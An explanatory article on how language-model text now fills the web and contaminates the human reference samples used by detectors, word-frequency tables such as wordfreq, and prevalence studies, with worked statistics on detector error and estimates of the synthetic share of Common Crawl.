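# Synthetic text on the web and the loss of a clean human reference

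## What a reference distribution is and which tools need one

A reference distribution is the body of text that a tool treats as normal human writing and compares other text with. Tools that need one include programs that detect machine-written essays, filters that choose web pages for training language models, tables of word frequencies, and tests of how human a chatbot sounds. The makers of these tools have often taken their reference from the web, assuming that people wrote the text there. That assumption is false for recent pages, some of which contain synthetic text, the usual name for writing that a language model produced or substantially rewrote. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited.

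### Texts as a distribution

A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study or training. Most open training corpora derive from Common Crawl, a public archive that a foundation of the same name has built since 2008 by regularly scanning the web. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's scan took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Much of the archive is not prose. Visokay and colleagues excluded every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left only 58 percent of the captures since January 2019.

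Statisticians treat a corpus as a sample from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every text that might have occurred. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that counting whole sentences cannot reveal these probabilities, because people keep inventing new sentences and even the entire web is too small. A language model instead assigns a probability to each next word and multiplies these probabilities together. In the bigram model, the simplest useful case, the probability of a word depends only on the word before it.

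Perplexity measures how badly a given model predicts a given text. For a text W of N words it is

perplexity(W) = P(W)^(−1/N)

where P(W) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. The root removes the effect of length, and low perplexity means predictable text. Jurafsky and Martin supply figures for a small example, a bigram model of 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley, California. Take the sentence "i want english food". The model gives 0.25 for "i" as the first word, 0.33 for "want" after "i", 0.0011 for "english" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "english" and 0.68 for the sentence ending there. The product is 0.000031. The ending counts as a prediction too, so N is 5, and the perplexity comes to about 8.0, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. For "i want chinese food" the same calculation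 gives about 5.6.

Chinese food is more predictable than English food because people in Berkeley asked for it more often, not because of anything in English grammar. Perplexity therefore depends on the model's corpus as much as on the text. Adding a batch of machine-written questions about English food to that corpus would lower the first figure, even if people spoke exactly as before. Jurafsky and Martin compare models built from Shakespeare with models built from the *Wall Street Journal*, find no overlap in the sentences they generate, and conclude that such a model is nearly useless for predicting text so unlike its own corpus.

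### Error rates

A detector gives each document a score and flags those above some threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of synthetic documents that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human documents that it flags (specificity is one minus this rate). Prevalence is the true share of documents in a collection that are synthetic. A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds harmless, but whether it is depends on prevalence. Suppose a detector with that rate and a sensitivity of 90 percent reads 10,000 documents:

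| Prevalence | Synthetic documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 75 | 3% |

When one document in a hundred is synthetic, more than half of the accusations fall on human writers.

The false positive rate also depends on the kind of human text. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of one detector, the open version of Pangram, so that it flagged 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark. They then ran it on control crawls from before 2022 and counted every flag as a false positive. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. At a rate of 4.5 percent, the second row of the table would show about 446 flagged human documents and the same 90 flagged synthetic ones. The false flags clustered within web domains,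 which suggests that page templates triggered them more than the prose did. The flagged pages seem unlikely to have been early machine text, since a stronger commercial detector from the same developer flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages, and the open version had flagged neither of those.

### The tools and their references

| Tool | What serves as its human reference | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
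| Word-frequency table | A large corpus of people's writing | An estimate of how common each word is |
| Supervised detector | Training examples labelled human | A judgement of whether a text is synthetic |
| Zero-shot detector | Human texts used to set its threshold | The same judgement, without labelled training examples |
| Perplexity filter | The corpus behind the scoring model | A decision to keep or drop a document |
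| Quality classifier | Pages chosen as examples of good writing | A decision on which pages enter a training corpus |
| Human-likeness measure | A sample of human text | A distance between a model's output and people's writing |
| Prevalence estimate | Control crawls | The synthetic share of a collection |

Even a zero-shot detector, which scores text with existing language models, needs a human reference. Somebody has to decide which scores are suspicious, and that decision depends on the scores that human texts receive.

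### Contaminated and outdated references

A contaminated reference is a sample that contains synthetic text but that its users believe is human. Anyone who downloads the August 2026 crawl has a contaminated reference if they treat it as a sample of human writing without separating the human text from the synthetic.

An outdated reference contains only human writing but is too old to represent how people write now. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested the effect of this by supposing that language models had spread just after 2010, so that only writing from 2010 or earlier could be trusted. They used such writing as the reference for a widely used method that estimates the AI-written share of a collection from its word statistics, then applied the method to human-written scientific abstracts. It put the AI-written share of sentences at 2.3 percent for 2010 and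 15.1 percent for 2020, although the true share was close to zero. Scientists' prose had changed over the decade, and the method counted this change as AI writing.

Adding newer text fixes an outdated reference but brings in contamination. Using only text from before 2022 avoids the contamination, but the sample becomes more outdated every year. The only solution Ren and colleagues know of is to pay people for writing that can be verified, though they note that paid writing differs in its own way from human writing in general.

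Synthetic text that enters a crawl unnoticed differs from synthetic data that developers make on purpose for training. Makers of detectors routinely produce the deliberate kind. They take texts from before 2022 and have a language model rewrite each one, so they know which text in each pair is human. They also know which model did the rewriting and how much synthetic text there is, and can keep it out of any human sample. A crawl has no such labels. If somebody publishes deliberately made text without its labels, it can turn up in the next crawl, and the distinction is lost. Whether training on model output damages the trained model, as the literature on model collapse holds, is a separate issue from whether a tool represents human writing accurately.

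### What contamination does to a measured distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome.

The statistician Peter Huber studied the case of a clean distribution with something foreign mixed in. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives Huber's 1964 model as (1 − e) times the clean distribution plus e times an unknown contaminant. Let H be human writing, M the output of the model under test, and R the reference, and suppose that a fraction e of the reference came from that very model. Then R = (1 − e)H + eM. Subtracting M from both sides leaves R − M = (1 − e)(H − M), so every difference shrinks by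 the same factor, and

TV(M, R) = (1 − e) × TV(M, H)

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) use this identity in a proof about statistical tests on contaminated data in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. If the true distance is 0.4 and a quarter of the reference is contaminated, the measured distance is 0.3, so the model appears closer to human writing than it is.

The equation is exact only when the contaminant is the model under test. An invented example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that every message opens with one of three words, and that a quarter of the reference comes from the source named at the head of each of the last three columns:

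| Opening word | People | Model under test | Reference with 25% from the same model | Reference with 25% from a similar model | Reference with 25% from a very different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Greetings | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Distance from model under test | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.425 |

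The similar model, which opens with the three words in the proportions 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, has nearly the same effect as the model itself. The very different model, which always writes "Hello", increases the measured distance. On the real web the contaminant is a mix of many models and versions, so the factor (1 − e) is only a guide to the size of the effect.

A prevalence figure also cannot be used directly as e, because e has to be measured in the unit the tool compares. A tool that counts words needs the synthetic share of words, but the 24 percent estimate is a share of pages, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised.

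For detectors the same arithmetic appears as a loss of accuracy. Ren and colleagues note that no classifier can separate two distributions with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above (1 + TV)/2. The ceiling is 70 percent at a distance of 0.4, and 65 percent at 0.3. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the matching formula for the error of a given classifier. When only the human sample is contaminated, and with the same synthetic text that the detector is meant to catch, it reduces to

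measured error = (1 − e) × true error + e/2

At e = 0.25, a true balanced error of 30 percent is measured as 35 percent, which agrees with the ceiling. A perfect detector would show an error of 12.5 percent, all of it from synthetic documents in the supposedly human pile that it had correctly flagged.

Contamination changes every detector's measured performance by the same linear function, so with enough data a contaminated test set still ranks detectors correctly, even though it misstates how good they are. Contamination can cause more trouble in training. Developers seldom minimise the error count directly, because it is hard to optimise, and instead use a smoother penalty such as the logistic loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that with penalties of this sort, contamination adds terms that vary from one classifier to another, so training may produce a different classifier from the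 one clean data would have produced.

If e were known, one could recover the true distance by dividing the measured distance by (1 − e), at least when the contaminant is the model under test. In practice e is an estimate. In the example, an estimate of 0.15 would correct the measured distance from 0.3 to about 0.35, still short of the true 0.4. In principle, even a very small error in e can do much more harm. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which a test built for one level of contamination fails completely when the true level is very slightly higher, however much data it receives. They chose those distributions to produce the failure, so the result shows what can happen in the worst case and doesn't predict what will happen with web text.

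### Machine text before ChatGPT

Text on the web was never written entirely by people. Templates have long filled pages with standard wording, and publishers used scripts to mass-produce pages to attract search-engine traffic. Free machine translation has been online since 1997.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues looked for machine translation in web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another and obtained 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, 57.1 percent of which belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. That percentage applies only to translated sentences; 9.4 percent of the unique English sentences in the crawls had any translation. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations scored on an automatic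 measure of quality. This pattern is the main evidence that machine translation produced them. It is indirect, but it held in all eight language directions they tested.

The widely translated material was also shorter and had lower perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model, so a filter that favours predictable text would tend to let it through. When Thompson and colleagues searched for the origin of a sample of these sentences, they found that most came from thin advice articles, on topics like deciding to be happy or being taken more seriously at work, probably published to earn advertising money.

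Machine translation falls outside the definition of synthetic text above, but it also contaminates a human reference, and it affects some languages far more than others. The advice articles showed no sign of having been translated into English and seem to have been written in English first, then translated into other languages, so English crawls from before 2022 remain a tolerable human sample. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the least text in the collection appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large fraction of web text in such low-resource languages. For a tool that works in one of them, even a crawl from before 2022 may be a poor record of how people write.

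## Why the wordfreq word-frequency dataset stopped

Wordfreq is a free software library that estimates how common words are in more than 40 languages. Its developers wanted it for jobs such as ranking headlines. A headline containing "Kasich" is a better match for a reader interested in the American politician John Kasich than one containing only "John", and a program can tell this if it knows which word is rarer. According to ConceptNet's blog post *wordfreq*, the developers looked for a word list drawn from a wide variety of text, found none, and made their own. ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4* mentions that the library was used to build ConceptNet itself, a database of relations between words. Academics who study changes in language also used wordfreq, according to Slashdot's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* (2024). In 2024 wordfreq's creator, Robyn Speer, announced that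 she would not update the data again.

### How wordfreq combined its sources

*wordfreq* requires at least three sources for each language, according to Speer's documentation. English has seven: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. The web pages come from OSCAR, a multilingual collection extracted from Common Crawl (*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*).

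For each word, wordfreq drops the sources with the highest and lowest frequencies, averages the others, and rescales the list so the frequencies add up to 1. Speer compares this to the scoring in Olympic figure skating. wordfreq gives each frequency as a proportion or on the Zipf scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. "The" has a Zipf value of 7.73, or about 5 percent of all English words, and "frequency" has 4.36, or about 23 occurrences per million.

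Dropping the extremes protects the estimate against one odd source, but not against several that change together. The table uses invented frequencies for "delve", per million words, and leaves out the final rescaling:

| Source | Before | Tenfold rise on the web only | Tenfold rise in four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| News | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Subtitles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Web pages | 5 | 50 | 50 |
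| Wikipedia | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Reddit | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Twitter | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Merged estimate | 3.8 | 4.0 | 20.2 |

The books, subtitles and much of the news in wordfreq come from fixed collections dating from 2012, 2018 and 2014. Synthetic text can't contaminate these collections, but an update that relied on them would be outdated.

### Speer's three reasons

In her notice *Why wordfreq will not be updated* (2024), Speer first argues that the web is now full of model output, and that counting it skews the word frequencies. In her view, nobody has reliable figures for how people have used language after 2021. She gives the example of "delve", which ChatGPT overuses, but does not measure how much model output there was.

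Her second reason is that text she used to get free had become expensive or unavailable. Twitter ended free access to its API, the interface through which programs collect posts, in February 2023, and Reddit began restricting its own that April, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*. Nieman Lab put Twitter's cheapest paid tier for researchers at $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, and its enterprise tier at $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Speer complains that Reddit sells its archives at a price only OpenAI will pay, and doubts that Twitter, by then renamed X, would have had anything valuable to offer even if it had opened its data. The source table in the documentation lists exactly three sources, one of them Twitter, for seven languages, including Indonesian, Tamil and Urdu. Without new tweets, an update would have left all seven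 with fewer sources than Speer's minimum.

Speer's third reason was that she no longer wanted to be part of a field that generative AI had taken over and that depended on closed data from OpenAI and Google. Collecting large amounts of text had once seemed harmless, but people had come to suspect, rightly in her view, that anyone doing it was training a model. She did not want to work on anything that could be mistaken for generative AI or could benefit it. A perfect filter for synthetic text would have addressed only one of her three reasons.

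### The arithmetic of "delve"

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) found "delves" in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts in 2024 as expected from its earlier trend.

Let h be the share of abstracts containing the word when people write unaided, m the share when a model has helped, and e the fraction of abstracts with such help. The observed share is then

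f = (1 − e)h + em

A frequency table records only f. If h had stayed on its old trend, a 28-fold rise in "delves" could mean that 13.5 percent of abstracts had model help and contained the word about 200 times as often as the others, or that half had help and contained it about 55 times as often. The rise could also have happened without any model use, if scientists had simply taken to the word. All three cases produce the same entry in the table, so nobody can tell from it whether people or models wrote the extra occurrences. The same is true of a table like wordfreq's, which counts occurrences instead of documents.

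### Excess vocabulary

To narrow the possibilities, Kobak and colleagues estimated h from earlier word frequencies. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and recorded which words each one contained. For every reasonably common word, they drew a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies and extended it to 2024. They skipped 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected that year's abstracts.

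The excess is the observed share minus the projected share. By the formula above, it equals e(m − h), and because m − h is at most 1, the excess is at most e. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected, so if the projection was right, models had processed at least 5.2 percent of abstracts.

A group of words gives a higher minimum, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6 percent, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4 percent. The average, 13.5 percent, is the published minimum for 2024. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), had data only up to June of that year and put the minimum at 10 percent.

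Kobak and colleagues also ran the calculation on earlier years to see whether vocabulary often jumps like this. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic brought 190 excess words in 2021, almost all of them content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, almost all stylistic. A new research topic would be unlikely to make "crucial" and "notably" more common across all of biomedicine.

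In August 2026 two of the same researchers returned with a method meant to estimate the share itself instead of a minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers and projected from five years, 2018 to 2022. They start from the same mixture formula, but set m to its largest possible value, 1, which gives

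e ≥ (f − h)/(1 − h)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, against a projected 33 percent. The old calculation gives a minimum of 17 percent and the new one gives 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. They then pool enough marker words that nearly every model-edited text should contain at least one. That makes m close to 1 in fact, and they treat the highest reliable minimum as the estimate:

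| Estimated share with model help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The last figure, 89 percent, counts every paper in which any part shows the excess vocabulary, so it does not measure the share of words that models wrote. Longer texts also have more chances to show that vocabulary. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections.

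### Would people have kept to the old trend?

All these estimates depend on the projected line. If people had begun to favour the marker words on their own, or had learned them from models, the method would count their unaided writing as model-assisted. The error can be large when the markers are already common. In one of Holzwarth and colleagues' analyses, 95 percent of papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed set, and an estimated 68 percent were written with model help. Together, these figures imply a projection of about 84 percent. If people's own usage had risen to 90 percent, the same observation would give an estimate of 50 percent.

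Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulated human authors used each word exactly as often after models arrived as before, so the test checked the arithmetic but not the assumption that human usage stayed the same.

The quiet years from 2013 to 2019 are better support, since they suggest that style words rarely leave their trend within two years. The assumption is weaker over longer periods. Ren and colleagues used writing from 2010 as the reference for 2020, and their experiment showed how far scientific prose can drift in a decade. Unlike a frozen sample, a projection allows for steady drift, but it cannot account for a change of direction. Holzwarth and colleagues themselves call linear extrapolation "more tenuous" as more time passes since the release of ChatGPT.

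Surveys offer a check that does not depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of respondents in mid-2025 reported using models for writing assistance, close to their own estimate of 77 percent for that year's full papers. The comparison is loose because Wiley surveyed only a few hundred people, from healthcare and other fields as well as academia, and asked about their habits, while the estimate concerns papers, most of which have several authors.

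Holzwarth and colleagues cite a study of spoken communication by Yakura and colleagues (2024) as some evidence that people have adopted the words themselves. Speech is useful here because nobody can paste a model's paragraph into a conversation, but a lecturer can still read out a script that a model drafted, and it is unclear from a word's rise after 2022 where speakers picked it up. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite Geng and Trotta (2025) for the opposite reaction in writing, where authors avoid words that have become known as signs of a model. Adoption would make the estimates too high and avoidance would make them too low, and it is unclear which effect is stronger.

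Both research teams believe, though neither measured it, that people's own vocabulary changes less and more slowly than published text changes through direct editing by models. This is plausible because an author can have a whole paper reworded in a minute, while habits take longer to form.

Estimates of model use can also be wrong because authors delete the telltale words from a model's draft, and this error may vary by country. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of full papers from the UK and 85 percent of those from South Korea were written with a model's help. Kobak and colleagues had already warned that such gaps might exist partly because native speakers are better at spotting and removing unnatural wording.

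### Punctuation and favoured words on the web

The vocabulary of web pages has moved in the same direction. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, drew 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. Among those published after ChatGPT's release, they counted features that models favour. The figures are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over six months:

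| Feature | From January 2023 | From July 2023 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 |
| 27 favoured words and phrases | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list. The favoured words include "delve" and "tapestry", but also everyday ones such as "key" and "significant".

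Bestvater and colleagues measure growth from the first column, and by that measure the favoured words have more than doubled. Most of that rise came within the first half-year. Measured from July 2023, the words are up by only about a fifth, whereas em dashes have multiplied by 2.7. The first period can include only pages a few months old at most, and these may have differed in kind from later samples. The counts are also weaker evidence about causes than those for the biomedical papers, because they lack a projection from before ChatGPT.

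Bestvater and colleagues connect the rise to the growth of AI-generated content online. The news site SFGATE, quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), took the same findings to mean that ChatGPT is beginning to influence how humans communicate. The counts are compatible with both readings because, like a frequency table that includes "delve", they don't record who wrote the words.

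### Spam before language models

Some readers of Speer's notice objected that web word counts had never been clean. On Hacker News, one commenter said that search-engine optimisation, writing pages so that they rank high in search results, had filled the web with repeated keywords and one-sentence paragraphs long before ChatGPT. Slashdot readers also blamed programs that reword other people's articles. Thompson and colleagues found mass-translated advice articles in web crawls from before 2020, which gives the objection some weight.

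Speer had anticipated the comparison with older spam. In the notice, she describes that spam as "manageable and often identifiable", whereas model output passes for ordinary prose and turns up everywhere. Wordfreq's design gives this distinction some support. If spam inflated a word's frequency only on web pages, the web would often have the highest figure for that word, and the merging rule would then discard that figure. Repeated keywords also tend to relate to whatever a page is selling, whereas the words that models overuse fit any subject. How well the rule worked in practice is unknown, because it is unclear how to measure wordfreq's accuracy, as Speer admits in the documentation.

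The data up to 2021 were an imperfect record of human usage, as the objection shows, but that does not explain the change that followed. Biomedical abstracts reach PubMed through journals rather than search rankings, and the frequency of hundreds of style words jumped there too.

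## How much of the web is synthetic

When Speer stopped updating wordfreq in 2024, she had no figure for how much of the web language models had written. By late 2026, at least four groups had estimated it, with headline figures from 10 to 50 percent. Much of that spread arises because some groups counted every page in a crawl and others counted only new pages or new articles. The largest study, by Visokay and colleagues, is also the only one of the four that corrects for both kinds of detector error, flagging human pages as synthetic and missing synthetic ones.

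### Sampling 71 crawls

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. A simple random sample would contain few pages from the web's most important sites, so they first ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank. A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there, and a link from a much-linked site raises it more than a link from an obscure one.

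The researchers divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, Vimeo and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers hold 99 percent of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. From each crawl, the researchers took every domain in the top tier and a random sample of domains from the others, then selected random pages from each domain. They collected 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains.

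This sample deliberately overrepresents pages from central sites. To describe the whole crawl, Visokay and colleagues grouped the pages by language, length, tier and domain ending, estimated the prevalence in each group, and averaged the estimates, weighting each group by its number of pages in the full crawl. Pollsters use the same technique, called poststratification, when their panel has too many graduates.

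The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 22.9 to 24.4. Growth in prevalence has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

### Correcting for detector error

The pages that a detector flags include synthetic pages that it caught and human pages that it mistook for synthetic:

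flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 25 percent of pages and catches 72.5 percent of synthetic ones. If its false-positive rate is 4.5 percent, the estimated share of synthetic pages is (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 30 percent. This is higher than the flagged share because missed synthetic pages outnumber wrongly flagged human pages. If the false-positive rate is 10 percent, the estimate is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.725 − 0.10), or 24 percent. Each additional percentage point in the false-positive rate lowers the estimate by slightly more than one point.

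Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.725 for the open version of Pangram, their main detector, on collections of English text generated entirely by models. They left out one collection because Pangram's developers had trained the detector on texts from the same source. Including that collection would have raised the sensitivity to 0.899 and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

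The false-positive rate in the formula depends on the clean human reference. Visokay and colleagues measured it on 30 control crawls, where it was 4.5 percent for English-only pages and 28.5 percent for bilingual ones, rather than using the 1 percent they had set on a benchmark. Using 1 percent would have raised the estimate in the first example from 30 percent to 34 percent, and the error would have been much larger for bilingual pages. If the detector flagged 25 percent of bilingual pages today, that would be less than the 28.5 percent it flagged before 2022, and with the measured rate the formula would return a negative prevalence.

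The false-positive rate varies among English-only pages too. In the control crawls, it was 7.9 percent in the most central tier and 2.7 percent in the least central, and 5.2 percent on .com domains compared with 2.2 percent on .edu. Comparing raw flag counts would therefore overestimate how synthetic central sites are relative to less central ones. Visokay and colleagues avoid this by letting the rate differ between groups of pages.

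Their full model does not plug fixed error rates into the formula. It treats the rates as uncertain and estimates them together with prevalence, using a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, although that detector performed little better than chance on web pages. The sensitivity that the model settled on for Pangram is well above the benchmark figure. Its published results imply at least 0.97 for English text before 2022 and about 0.93 afterwards. The choice matters about as much as the false-positive rate, as the estimates for a flagged share of 25 percent show:

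| False-positive rate | Prevalence if sensitivity is 0.725 | Prevalence if sensitivity is 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 26% |
| 4.5% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 24% | 18% |

Researchers would need a large set of recent web pages of known authorship to find out which sensitivity is right, and Visokay and colleagues did not have one. If the benchmark figure is closer to the truth, the web contains more synthetic text than they report.

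### Error rates after 2021

No crawl from 2022 onwards is known to be almost free of synthetic text. The flagged share therefore depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate, all of which are unknown. A rise in flags could mean that synthetic pages have become more common, or that the detector now flags human pages more often, perhaps because website templates have changed or people have picked up phrases from models. The control crawls are too old to show whether the false-positive rate has changed in this way.

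Visokay and colleagues therefore have to assume how far the error rates may have moved. They express this assumption as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values, set before seeing the data. In their model, each error rate can shift only once, at the start of 2022. If the false-positive rate was 4.5 percent before the shift, their prior gives about a two-in-three chance that the later rate lies between 2.8 and 7.2 percent, and about a 4 percent chance that it exceeds 10 percent. The prior for sensitivity is tighter because the later crawls provide no clean way to separate a fall in sensitivity from a fall in prevalence.

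They refitted the model under other assumptions:

| Assumption about error rates after 2021 | Prevalence in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| They stayed the same | 27.7% |
| They changed once, as in the published model | 23.6% |
| They changed once, in 14 variants of the model | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| The false-positive rate kept drifting (pilot sample) | 9% to 22% |

The first assumption fits the data much worse than the second, so the detectors' performance did change in some way. The data could not distinguish a single change from continual drift. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift, a growing number of false positives accounted for the latest rise in flags, and the estimated share of synthetic text fell towards the end of the series. They kept the assumption of a single change and describe the 2026 level as conditional on it. The published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent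 also assumes a single change, so it greatly understates the uncertainty.

A falling prevalence is hard to believe, though. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector that flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and found the same steady increase as with the open version. False positives could explain that increase only if they were much more common on later pages.

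The published model may also err slightly in the other direction, by overcounting. It puts prevalence at 1.9 percent in December 2021, when there should have been almost no synthetic text. Detector error may likewise account for a percentage point or two of the 2026 figure.

### Which pages are synthetic

The overall figure hides large differences between kinds of page. These are the estimates for August 2026:

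| Kind of page | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

If a developer treats recent English pages as human writing, about a third of their reference is synthetic. Using only .gov pages lowers that share to about 6 percent.

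Some of these gaps could arise because the groups differ in other ways. For example, .com pages are more often in English, and English pages are more often synthetic. Visokay and colleagues checked this by giving every type of domain the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers. The gap between .com and .gov narrowed from 23.6 points to 18.9, and the gap between central and obscure sites hardly changed.

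Most of the growth has been on obscure sites. Overall prevalence rose by 21.7 points between December 2021 and August 2026, and the two lowest tiers accounted for 17.1 of those points. These tiers hold about 70 percent of pages, so they would have accounted for most of the growth even if prevalence had risen equally everywhere. But prevalence also rose faster there, by 24 points compared with 16 in the other four tiers.

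People probably read less synthetic text than the page count suggests. Averaged over all the crawls, the most central tier holds 4 percent of pages but 30 percent of PageRank, so a reader who followed links at random would spend far more than 4 percent of their time there. In word counts and training corpora, however, a page on an obscure site can matter as much as a page of the same length on a famous one.

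The language comparison is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. On a benchmark of non-English text, the open Pangram detector caught only 36 percent of the synthetic documents. More than half of the sampled non-English pages are in languages that none of the test collections covers. Depending on the model's assumptions, the estimate for non-English pages ranges from 13.3 to 18.4 percent, or 22.3 percent if the error rates never changed. Every version of the estimate is below the English figure, so English pages do seem to be more synthetic, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate is also of little use for judging any particular language, because it combines languages as different as Japanese, Spanish, Urdu and Dutch.

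The difference by length has a similar weakness. Detectors tend to miss more synthetic text on short pages, but the model assumes the same sensitivity for short and long pages. Part of the apparent gap may therefore be short synthetic pages that the detector missed.

### Why other studies give 10, 35 and 50 percent

Bestvater and colleagues published a much lower figure in August 2026. They drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and ran the open Pangram detector on them. In the July 2026 crawl, the detector flagged 10 percent of all pages and 35 percent of those published since ChatGPT's release.

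Pew's estimate of 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8 percent for English-only pages came from the same archive and the same detector. Detector error cannot account for the difference. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and correcting for that false positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.725 would raise the 10 percent only to 12.6 percent.

The studies also counted different pages, which explains more of the difference between their estimates. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters, whereas Bestvater and colleagues used the whole page's text and describe no minimum length. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent of pages if they had counted every English page without extracting the main text. Pew's 10 percent is below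 this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

Pew's stricter threshold may explain some of the remaining difference. Bestvater and colleagues flagged every page that scored at least 0.2 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1, a cut-off they chose so that the open version would match the commercial one. Since their threshold flagged about 1 percent of early pages and Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5 percent, the looser setting could add around three percentage points of wrongly flagged human pages. That would be enough to reconcile Pew's result with the bottom of the range. The top would still be too high unless Pew's cut-off also missed a good deal of synthetic text.

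Pew's 35 percent covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which are 10 to 15 percent of all pages. Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge that these pages are not a random subset of the web, and note that their result matches a study of the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. That study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), estimated that about 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

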